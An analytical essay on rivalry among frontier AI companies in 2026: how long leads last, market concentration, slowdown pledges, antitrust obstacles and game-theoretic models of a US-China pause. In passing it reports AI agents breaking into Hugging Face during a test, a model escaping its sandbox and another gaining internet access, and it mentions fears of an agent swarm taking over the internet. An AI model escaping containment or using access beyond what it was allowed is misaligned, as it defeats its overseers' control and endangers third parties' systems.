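|---|---|---|
| Four times as fast | 12 | 3 months |
| Twice as fast | 36 | 9 months |
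| No faster | 48 | 12 months |

A smaller change of this kind has already happened. Before models that reason at length appeared in late 2024, the record on Epoch's index rose by 6 points a year. It has since risen by 14 points a year, so a three-month lead now amounts to 3.5 points, up from 1.5. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures of progress and attributes it to these reasoning models.

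A single model can also exceed the usual pace of progress. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026 scored about 8 points higher than the company's best model from two months earlier. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculates that such a gain had previously taken about six months. OpenAI followed later in April with GPT-5.5, which AISI lists alongside Mythos Preview as one of the largest advances in cyber capability it had seen.

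There is good evidence that AI can now progress further in the same number of months than before, but none yet that a leader speeds up while its nearest competitors do not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have very large amounts of computing power and strong models of their own to use in research. The rows of the table in which the follower lags are more relevant to smaller companies and Chinese ones.

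### Whether AI markets tip to one company

A company that leads for a few months can make a lot of money. The weaker version of the all-or-nothing view is that that company would then take the whole market.

Legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Training a model costs a lot but answering one more question costs little, so the average cost falls as a company gains customers. Those customers also generate data that may improve the model and attract more customers. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training costs keep competitors out only if those costs are high relative to sales.

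They give the example of a model that costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run, and brings in $10 billion. If two companies each trained such a model and split the customers equally, each would take in $5 billion and spend $3.5 billion. Together they would spend $7 billion, compared with $6 billion for a single company, so the market would still fit the textbook definition of a natural monopoly, but both could make a profit.

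The conclusion depends heavily on the fixed cost. If it were above $2.5 billion, two equal companies would both lose money at those prices, while a single company would stay profitable up to $5 billion. The cost of the final training run also understates the fixed cost, since a company must pay for all the experiments that came before it. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier developers lose money, which they attribute mainly to investment in research and growth. That explanation is reasonable while sales are growing quickly, but if every new model requires as much research as the last, research is also a fixed cost.

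Their better argument is that followers can catch up cheaply. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million, while OpenAI had spent over $100 million on the weaker GPT-4. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research behind the model. A company can therefore charge monopoly prices only for work that no cheaper model can yet do. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within a point of Claude Fable 5 at a cost of $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Anthropic's model.

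The two sides also disagree about data from customers. Goldstein and Salib think it matters less than it did, because developers now improve models mainly by letting them practise on problems in virtual environments that engineers build. Interconnects argues that the same change makes access to real users more valuable. If Interconnects is right, the leader's customers could still help it stay ahead.

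Predictions that one company would dominate AI have a poor record. In 2017 Google had the money, the data centres and the transformer (the design behind today's language models), but two start-ups still overtook it. Yet followers do not take all of the leader's income. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that open models such as Kimi K3 can do much of the coding work that had raised Anthropic's annual revenue to more than $65 billion. Anthropic had earned that money while others were catching up, and many customers will pay extra for a slightly better model. This looks like a market in which a few large companies take turns leading and lose some sales when a rival gains, but seldom face a threat to their existence.

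### What a lead of months would need to become decisive

Power over rivals is harder to judge from market evidence, because a single success could be enough to gain it. For a lead of a few months to give a decisive advantage, AI would have to speed up research far more than it has so far. Turning a three-month lead into a gap of five years of ordinary progress would require research to move twenty times as fast as before. The extra research would also have to produce something useful for coercion and not run into limits such as the time physical experiments take.

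The leader would then have to use its advantage before the lead ran out. Suppose its AI designs a new weapon that takes a year to build. If the follower reaches the same design three months later and builds as fast, the leader has the only such weapon for three months. Those three months are enough only if the leader can disarm the follower before they end, and the follower has a year's warning if it learns what the leader is building. A leader whose factories were also much faster would have longer, but the follower could try to sabotage them or threaten war first.

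Cyberattack is the most plausible way to turn a short lead into power quickly, because software needs no factory, but here too a follower can fight back. CAISI, the US government's testing body, judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest American models. But Epoch showed in October that a successor, GLM 5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. A leader would have to break into everyone else's systems and also protect its own almost completely against models like this. Its better AI would help with both, but the leader could not fix the software in every hospital and power station in a few months.

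A company would also have to contend with its own government, which can inspect its data centres, cut off their electricity or take them over. The company would have to outgrow that control without alarming anyone during the months when it could still be stopped. A state that had taken over the leading company, or was working closely with it, would not have this problem.

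## What rival AI companies did in 2026 when a shared slowdown was proposed

If leads among frontier developers last only months, a company should be able to slow down alongside its rivals without risking its survival. In 2026 the heads of four frontier developers publicly backed a shared slowdown, and OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some of their own training. But by early December no company had accepted a limit on its pace that also applied to a rival.

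| Date in 2026 | Step | Did it depend on rivals? | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic offers to slow down or pause if others verifiably do | Yes | No joint pause |
| July | 1,171 employees ask for tools to pace AI | Yes, and on governments | Company heads took up the idea |
| July to October | OpenAI pauses some of its training | No | Training resumed |
| 12 September | Amodei proposes inspectors, common limits and global coordination | Only the inspectors did not | Inspectors at work in Anthropic, no common limits |
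| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | They signed together, but each polices itself | No penalty or enforcer |
| 9 November | Ten companies sign the Paris Call | They signed together | No deadlines or common risk limits |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay in training its next model | No | Start moved to January |

### Offers to slow down if others do

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier safety commitments with a looser policy. According to Futurism, the company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now offered "no commitments, only statements of intent".

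In June Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to check on the others. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Nobody has built such a system, so Anthropic's offer has not yet required it to slow down or pause.

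The next month, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. It did not ask the signatories' employers to slow down, and said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording.

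Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* gives the usual description of the problem, that any company that slows down alone risks defeat. The same risk exists in an assurance game, where each company prefers to slow down if the others do. Anthropic in effect claims to be playing an assurance game, since it says it would not race if its rivals had verifiably slowed down.

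Four companies that each promise to pause if the other three do can all keep their word without any of them pausing, so conditional offers do not start a slowdown by themselves. In the earlier example, a company slowed down only if it was at least two-thirds sure that its rival would. If it has three rivals that decide independently, and one racer is enough to spoil the result, each rival must be about 87% likely to slow down for the company to be that sure of all three. Public statements can raise that confidence by showing each company what the others think. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, and he hoped that the companies would start designing it before the government got involved.

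### Amodei's plan and the endorsements

On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

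His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevents this. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it can take on its own.

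That step is still useful to the other companies, because secret research is the kind of cheating they find hardest to deter. An evaluator inside the company can see a training run long before customers see the model. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes evaluators with offices, access badges and company laptops. Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) reports that the evaluators have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and can publish their findings without its editorial control. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

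He also promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". This should appeal to companies that care about their rank, since nobody falls behind if everyone slows down equally. It appeals less to a company that is behind and expects to overtake its rivals.

Rival CEOs replied within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" after an hour, although he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at lunchtime that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening, Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI as well, and said it did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. He accepted that the shift towards safety would involve trade-offs (Deccan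 Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

None of the four said how much he would slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the proposal was an attempt at regulatory capture. In October, Altman explained to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to pace the technology, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

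### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had already stopped some of its training by then. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in forced it to pause. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that on 18 August the company announced it was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

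OpenAI paused each time without requiring its rivals to do the same, but each pause followed a failure in its own systems. A factory also stops its machines after an accident, even if its competitors keep theirs running, because it would suffer much of the harm from the next one. Slowing down to reduce a danger that everyone shares is harder, so these pauses need not contradict the claim that competition keeps any company from slowing down alone.

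The pauses give some idea of how a short stop affects a company's competitive position. Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which tied with OpenAI's best model, at about the time the last pause ended, and in November Artificial Analysis still ranked OpenAI second. So a leading company could stop for 11 days without dropping out of contention. OpenAI also kept selling products. On 29 September, while its most advanced training was on hold, it presented a new personal assistant and various other products at its annual developer conference.

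### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On the same day, President Trump gathered the companies at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a single page that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards.

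Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord has no legal force (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although the White House was considering whether to give it some (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). It sets no penalty for companies that break their promises and assigns no one to check compliance. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

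A company that signed gave up very little and wasn't put at a disadvantage to the other five. The accord is therefore weak evidence of whether these companies would accept a limit that required a real sacrifice. It could matter more if they let the outside evaluators do their work, because a later agreement on the pace of development would need the same evaluators.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, is similar, and neither document asks anyone to slow down. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Google and Meta did not sign. Sharing alerts is a sensible first step, since companies give up little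 by doing it.

### Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff away from capabilities work, and its current products are not affected (Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

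Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Scores on Epoch AI's scale have recently risen by 14 points a year, so six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, twice the margin by which Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's best model in Epoch's September data. If the next model would raise Anthropic's annual revenue of $65 billion by a fifth, selling it six weeks later would cost the company about $1.5 billion.

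The pause may slow Anthropic much less than it appears to. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake delay. Embedded evaluators should be able to determine whether the delay is real, and Amodei says they have begun work.

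Six weeks is also short compared with the time Anthropic now saves by working faster. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if Anthropic had stopped all research for six weeks, it could do in the remaining 46 weeks of the year what used to take 92.

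Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei considers this a small first step towards a speed limit. If a company trained such a model every ten weeks, and each one made research 10% faster than the last, using the older model for two of those ten weeks would reduce average research speed by less than 2%. The rule would matter more if each new model sped up research a great deal, which is what Amodei fears.

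Altman responded hours later by proposing limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. These limits could loosen as safety measures improve (Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). No rival is known to have matched Anthropic's delay by early December, though they had only had a few days to do so.

### Releases and investment in the same months

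The companies kept releasing stronger models through the autumn. In October and November, three new models in turn took first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. These releases broke no promise, since Amodei had written in September that pacing did not mean halting and that progress would "still seem fast". Some of the models were probably already in training when he wrote that. Any effect of the September plan on releases is more likely to appear in 2027.

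Investors meanwhile gave the companies more money to compete with. Anthropic raised $81 billion on 19 November in the largest public offering on record, after warning in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI postponed its own offering. Altman said the delay would let the company make safety decisions with confidence, but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

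So much money could make restraint harder or easier. Shareholders who paid for rapid growth may resist a slowdown, but the developer most likely to break an agreement is one about to run out of cash, and Anthropic is now far from that. Its shareholders did not punish the delay, at least at first, since the share price rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

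American antitrust law gives companies a reason not to agree on a slowdown even if they all want one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts consider no justification for them. A coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

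Courts might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act, because Congress had already decided that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company that relied on this would risk years of litigation.

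The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, the others stop work on similar models, and they all resume once the danger has been dealt with. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself under public pressure, because a court must find an agreement before it can find a breach. The risk is higher if each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can then order pauses, and highest if the companies sign a formal agreement with one another. But the formal agreement is also the most likely to hold. Commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties make a pause credible to rivals, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists.

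On 18 September, six days after the endorsements, paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI) and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). On Felstead's account of the law, public posts supporting the same idea fall far short of an agreement, so the companies' best defence may be that they have not agreed on anything.

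Such claims can still be expensive, because successful plaintiffs receive three times their losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 million subscribers each pay $240 a year and that a slowdown makes the service worth 5% less to them. Each subscriber loses $12 a year, or $600 million in total, so the companies would owe $1.8 billion for every year of the slowdown.

### Whether the companies need an exemption

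The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", or building a barrier against new competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

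Many antitrust specialists also oppose an exemption, though some think the law already leaves enough room for cooperation on safety. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association, asked a group of them whether competitors who slow down for safety need special protection. Most said no, but many wanted guidance from antitrust agencies, such as telling companies in advance whether the government would object to a particular plan. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that kept competitors out. Another warned that the *Professional Engineers* case may bar courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

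These views conflict less than they seem to, because "cooperation" covers very different activities. Existing law probably lets competitors do most testing of each other's models and sharing of incident reports, since neither reduces what they sell. The legality of a pact to halt training is much more doubtful. Guidance would also help less with such a pact, since Felstead notes that a federal decision not to prosecute does not bind state attorneys general.

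Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that obliges every developer to stop at a given danger threshold. A company that obeys a law is not conspiring with anyone. This may be one reason Amodei's second essay is mostly about legislation, whereas his first put more weight on coordination between companies. He now wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would also solve the problem of trust, because it would bind rivals too.

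The absence of a pact in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the companies did not want one. But antitrust law does not fully explain why there was none. The car makers who held back AdBlue colluded for five years even though it was illegal. No law stopped any AI company from slowing down alone or stating exactly what limit it would accept.

### Why the company heads endorsed a slowdown

The simplest explanation is that the company heads meant what they said. If they fear a shared catastrophe more than coming second, they should be willing to accept inspection, ask for rules that bind themselves and slow down when others do, but they need not stop alone. RogerDearnaley, a reader who discussed Anthropic's delay, supposed that a fast race would turn out well about 80% of the time if Anthropic led it and 60% if someone else did. A company that believed this would be right to support a common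 slowdown and to refuse to stop by itself.

Anthropic's conduct fits this explanation fairly well. It gave the evaluators access before any other company had to, and it delayed a model without an accident forcing it to. The fear inside the company also seems real. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", a safety lead who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. There is much less evidence about Google and SpaceXAI, whose leaders endorsed the plan but are not known to have delayed anything. Nobody has run the decisive test, which would be to offer all the companies a verified common limit and see which ones refuse.

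A wish to shape regulation would also explain the endorsements, especially their timing. They came less than two months before the midterm elections, when members of Congress were pressing to act on AI and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Companies with this motive would be expected to ask for protection from lawsuits and for mild federal rules that override stricter state ones. They did ask for the antitrust exemption. But Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from liability, as Mowshowitz notes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Anthropic also made its conditional offer three months before the rush in Congress.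 The motive probably affected when the others spoke more than it affected what Amodei asked for.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A leader has an obvious interest in keeping its lead, but companies behind Anthropic also supported the plan. Musk, whose company was not in the lead, was the first to agree, and Google endorsed the plan eight days after Artificial Analysis had ranked it seventh. Google's support is not conclusive, because it may have known that a much better model was weeks away, but it is evidence against the idea that only the leader wanted a slowdown.

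A broader version of this explanation, in which all four companies could gain at the expense of newcomers, holds up better. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares them to drug companies that design an approval process so costly that makers of generic drugs cannot enter the market. Inspections and audits do burden small companies more. A rule that costs $100 million a year would take less than 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue but 20% of the revenue of a start-up with $500 million in sales. But companies that sincerely wanted a slowdown would ask for much the same rule, since a slowdown fails if someone outside it can build the same model. Whether the companies accept exemptions for developers far from the frontier would be better evidence of their motives.

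The last possibility is that the endorsements were cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker and so reveal nothing. If so, we would expect vague promises and no sacrifice. That describes the White House Accord and the Paris Call well, and so far it also describes Musk's and Hassabis's support. OpenAI's pauses were a sacrifice, but its own failures caused them. Anthropic's delay is the clearest exception. The company acted without the government, 11 weeks after Sacks had dared AI companies to do so. However, Anthropic's share price rose. The rise may have had other causes, but if the announcement caused it, the delay was not much of a sacrifice.

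Amodei expects good practices to spread through a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and he says those companies soon take an interest in it. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence so that it can lead the race on safety, and that this pushes its rivals to run both races. Companies seem to copy a practice most readily when it demands little of them. Altman agreed within days to let in evaluators, who demand little of a company and make cheating easier to detect. A six-week delay is a bigger sacrifice, and Anthropic is still the only company to have chosen one without an accident prompting it. Companies that put moderate weight on relative gains would behave this way, because they willingly keep to a limit only if the sacrifice is small compared with the safety it brings.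 But so would companies that didn't care about relative gains at all and doubted that anyone else would slow down.

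## How rivalry between the United States and China limits restraint among companies

If one American company slows down alone, it loses ground to its American competitors, but the country keeps its lead because another American company is close behind. The companies can avoid losing ground to each other by agreeing to slow down together, but Chinese developers then catch up with them all, which can create a problem for the American government.

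### The lead as a budget

In his September essay, Berkowitz reports, Amodei wrote that democracies can safely slow AI only by as much as American companies lead their authoritarian rivals, above all China. If they slow it further, he argued, Chinese projects will pull ahead and endanger national security. *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that he told CBS the next day that everyone should eventually agree on a speed limit. He was unsure whether this was possible, because the military advantage of being first is so great. Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reports that by December he supported a full pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China.

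This is close to Grieco's "defensive positionalist", who cares most about not falling behind. Amodei would let the American lead shrink but not disappear.

David Sacks does not want the United States to give up any of its AI lead over China. In June he estimated the lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). He does not object to a company slowing itself down, but he wants product liability, rather than government approvals, to discipline AI companies (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). These positions are consistent because a rule for all companies might reduce the national lead even though one cautious company does not. President Trump went further and called the slowdown proposal a conspiracy that helps China (Hsiao (2026),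 in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

How much restraint a lead allows is a matter of simple arithmetic. Suppose the leader is *L* months of progress ahead and slows to a fraction *v* of its rival's pace. It then loses *1 − v* months of its lead every month, so the lead lasts

*L/(1 − v)*

months. With a lead of six months, slowing to half speed uses it up in twelve months. Slowing to three quarters of full speed uses it up in 24, and stopping completely in six.

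In all three cases the leader ends up six months behind where it would otherwise have been. The leader can take the delay all at once or gradually, but it will fall behind if the total exceeds its lead. Even a nine-month lead, the top of Sacks's range, is shorter than the extra year or two of safety research that Amodei wants. On these figures, American companies cannot get that time unless China slows down too or depends on them for its progress.

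The same arithmetic also weakens Sacks's warning about regulation. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an online essay, estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. If American progress were 2% slower, a six-month lead would take 25 years to disappear. If every American frontier developer had copied Anthropic's six-week delay, nearly a quarter of that lead would have been lost. Sacks's warning is therefore a strong objection to a long pause but a weak one to testing and inspection.

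### If the follower depends on the leader

The calculation so far assumes that China keeps its pace whatever American companies do. If Chinese developers depend on copying American ones, as *America First* suggests, they would slow down too, and no treaty would be needed. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, provides a way to test the idea. In Gan's model, the follower's speed is

*a + δG*

where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the gap between it and the leader, and *δ* is the share of that gap it closes each month by learning from the leader. As the gap narrows, there is less left to learn. If the leader stops, a follower whose own research runs at a constant speed catches up after

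*(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)*

months, where *ln* is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace, with only 20% of its progress coming from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower moves at nearly full speed at first but slows towards a fifth of that speed as it runs out of things to copy. It takes twelve months to catch up, instead of the six it would need at full speed. The table applies the formulas to other cases.

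| Share of the follower's progress from its own research | How long the lead lasts if the leader stops | Lead left after a year at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | none |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 1.1 months |
| 50% | 8.3 months | 2.2 months |
| 20% | 12 months | 3.0 months |

A follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the last row, the leader could stay at half speed indefinitely, and its lead would settle at a little over two months. But it would have less time to react if something went wrong, because the follower could catch up in about seven months instead of twelve if the leader halted.

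Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from its own research. In Gan's scenario, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader, but this figure follows from assuming a lead of about six months and a catch-up time of about twelve, both borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With the same catch-up time, a lead of four months would imply 94% and a lead of eight months 58%. *America First* acknowledges that Chinese companies invented several techniques that American ones now use.

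*America First* also suggests that American companies could slow their releases more than their internal work. This could preserve their lead, but it would do little about accidents during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July.

### China's shortage of computing power

Chinese companies also have far fewer chips than American ones. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Huawei will have 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis that Anthropic cites (The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*). These figures exaggerate the gap between the two countries'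 developers, because Chinese companies also use smuggled chips and rent computers abroad. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the overall American advantage at about tenfold.

In Gan's model, a developer needs four times the computing power to do research twice as fast, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would work at about a third of its speed. If the leader stopped completely with a six-month lead, a follower that could copy nothing would need about 19 months to catch up. If the leader kept working at full speed, that follower would fall further behind every year. But Chinese models have stayed roughly seven months behind on average, partly because their developers learn from American ones.

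Amodei wants to give the leader more time by tightening controls on chips, smuggling and the copying of models. Gan's figures suggest that this works, but that small cuts add little time. If the leader is six months ahead and the follower needs twelve months to catch up, cutting either the follower's own research or what it learns from the leader by 10% gives the leader about 0.6 more months. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds about three months.

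The benefit of a pause depends largely on how the leader uses the time. In Gan's scenario, a race between the two countries at full speed carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. If the leader pauses alone for twelve months and uses its research computers for safety work, the chance falls to 29%. If it uses them to serve customers instead, the chance falls only to 71%. A ceiling on the monthly risk from the leader's own AI raises the overall chance of catastrophe to 97%, because it slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous and the less careful follower can catch up.

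These figures come from a scenario and are not forecasts. They assume that whoever finishes first can end the danger from the other side's AI. If the first to finish cannot do this, the chance of catastrophe is 94% with the twelve-month safety pause and 99% without it. American restraint alone would then achieve very little, which is the best argument for including China.

### How long an agreement with China could last

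If both countries pause AI development, the gap in capability between them stays the same, but Gan finds that the agreement would still become harder to keep over time. Both countries would continue to build data centres, and computing power doubles every six months, so a country that secretly restarted its research later would have more computing power to do it with. The follower would need twelve months to catch up in secret at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year, and 5.7 months after two years.

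Each government in the model gets 2.5 from a joint pause and 1 from a race. A government that breaks the agreement gets 3.2 if the other side does not find out in time. If the other side does, it restarts its own research and both get 1. Inspectors therefore need about a 32% chance of catching a breach in time, since

*0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5*

and cheating is then worth no more than complying. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to look more often to keep the same chance. The inspections cost each government about 0.9 at the start and 1.8 after two years. But a pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so by then both would rather race than pay. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months.

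Several changes move that date:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months | 10.9 |
| Both sides must do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | never holds |

By the same reasoning, an agreement that also froze the number of chips would suspend the time pressure. It would also be easier to verify than a ban on research, because data centres are large and visible.

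The gap in computing power between the United States and China helps make an agreement possible. If a follower six months behind had as many computers as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not begin at the original cost of inspection. A treaty will probably become harder to police if China's chipmakers catch up, which is some reason to seek one early.

Concern about relative gains shortens the agreement further. If each government subtracts *r* times the other's payoff, including what the other spends on inspections, a joint pause loses much more of its value to each than a successful breach does. With an *r* of 0.1, the agreement lasts about ten months. Above an *r* of about 0.22, it cannot begin. Gan's payoffs already include a large value for strategic control, so this adds hostility to a game that already has some, but it shows how little concern about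 relative gains the agreement can withstand.

Greater danger does not always make an agreement to pause easier to sustain. The threat to restart development deters cheating only if the other side believes it, and restarting means a race. If a race carries the 80% risk in Gan's scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, and the follower knows it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4.

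Gan chose most of these values for illustration, so the dates are weak evidence about a real treaty. In the model, being overtaken, even briefly, is also a serious loss. In the main example, a follower that broke the pause would get ahead for a while, but the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first. A government that cared only about finishing first would have less to fear from a breach and would need fewer inspections.

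### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The American and Chinese governments discussed AI several times in 2026 but are not known to have discussed terms for a pause. After their leaders met in May, China announced a dialogue on AI, while the United States initially issued no similar statement (CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*).

The September summit in Washington produced statements from both governments saying they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents, and they scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump said he would leave regulation "exactly where it is" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

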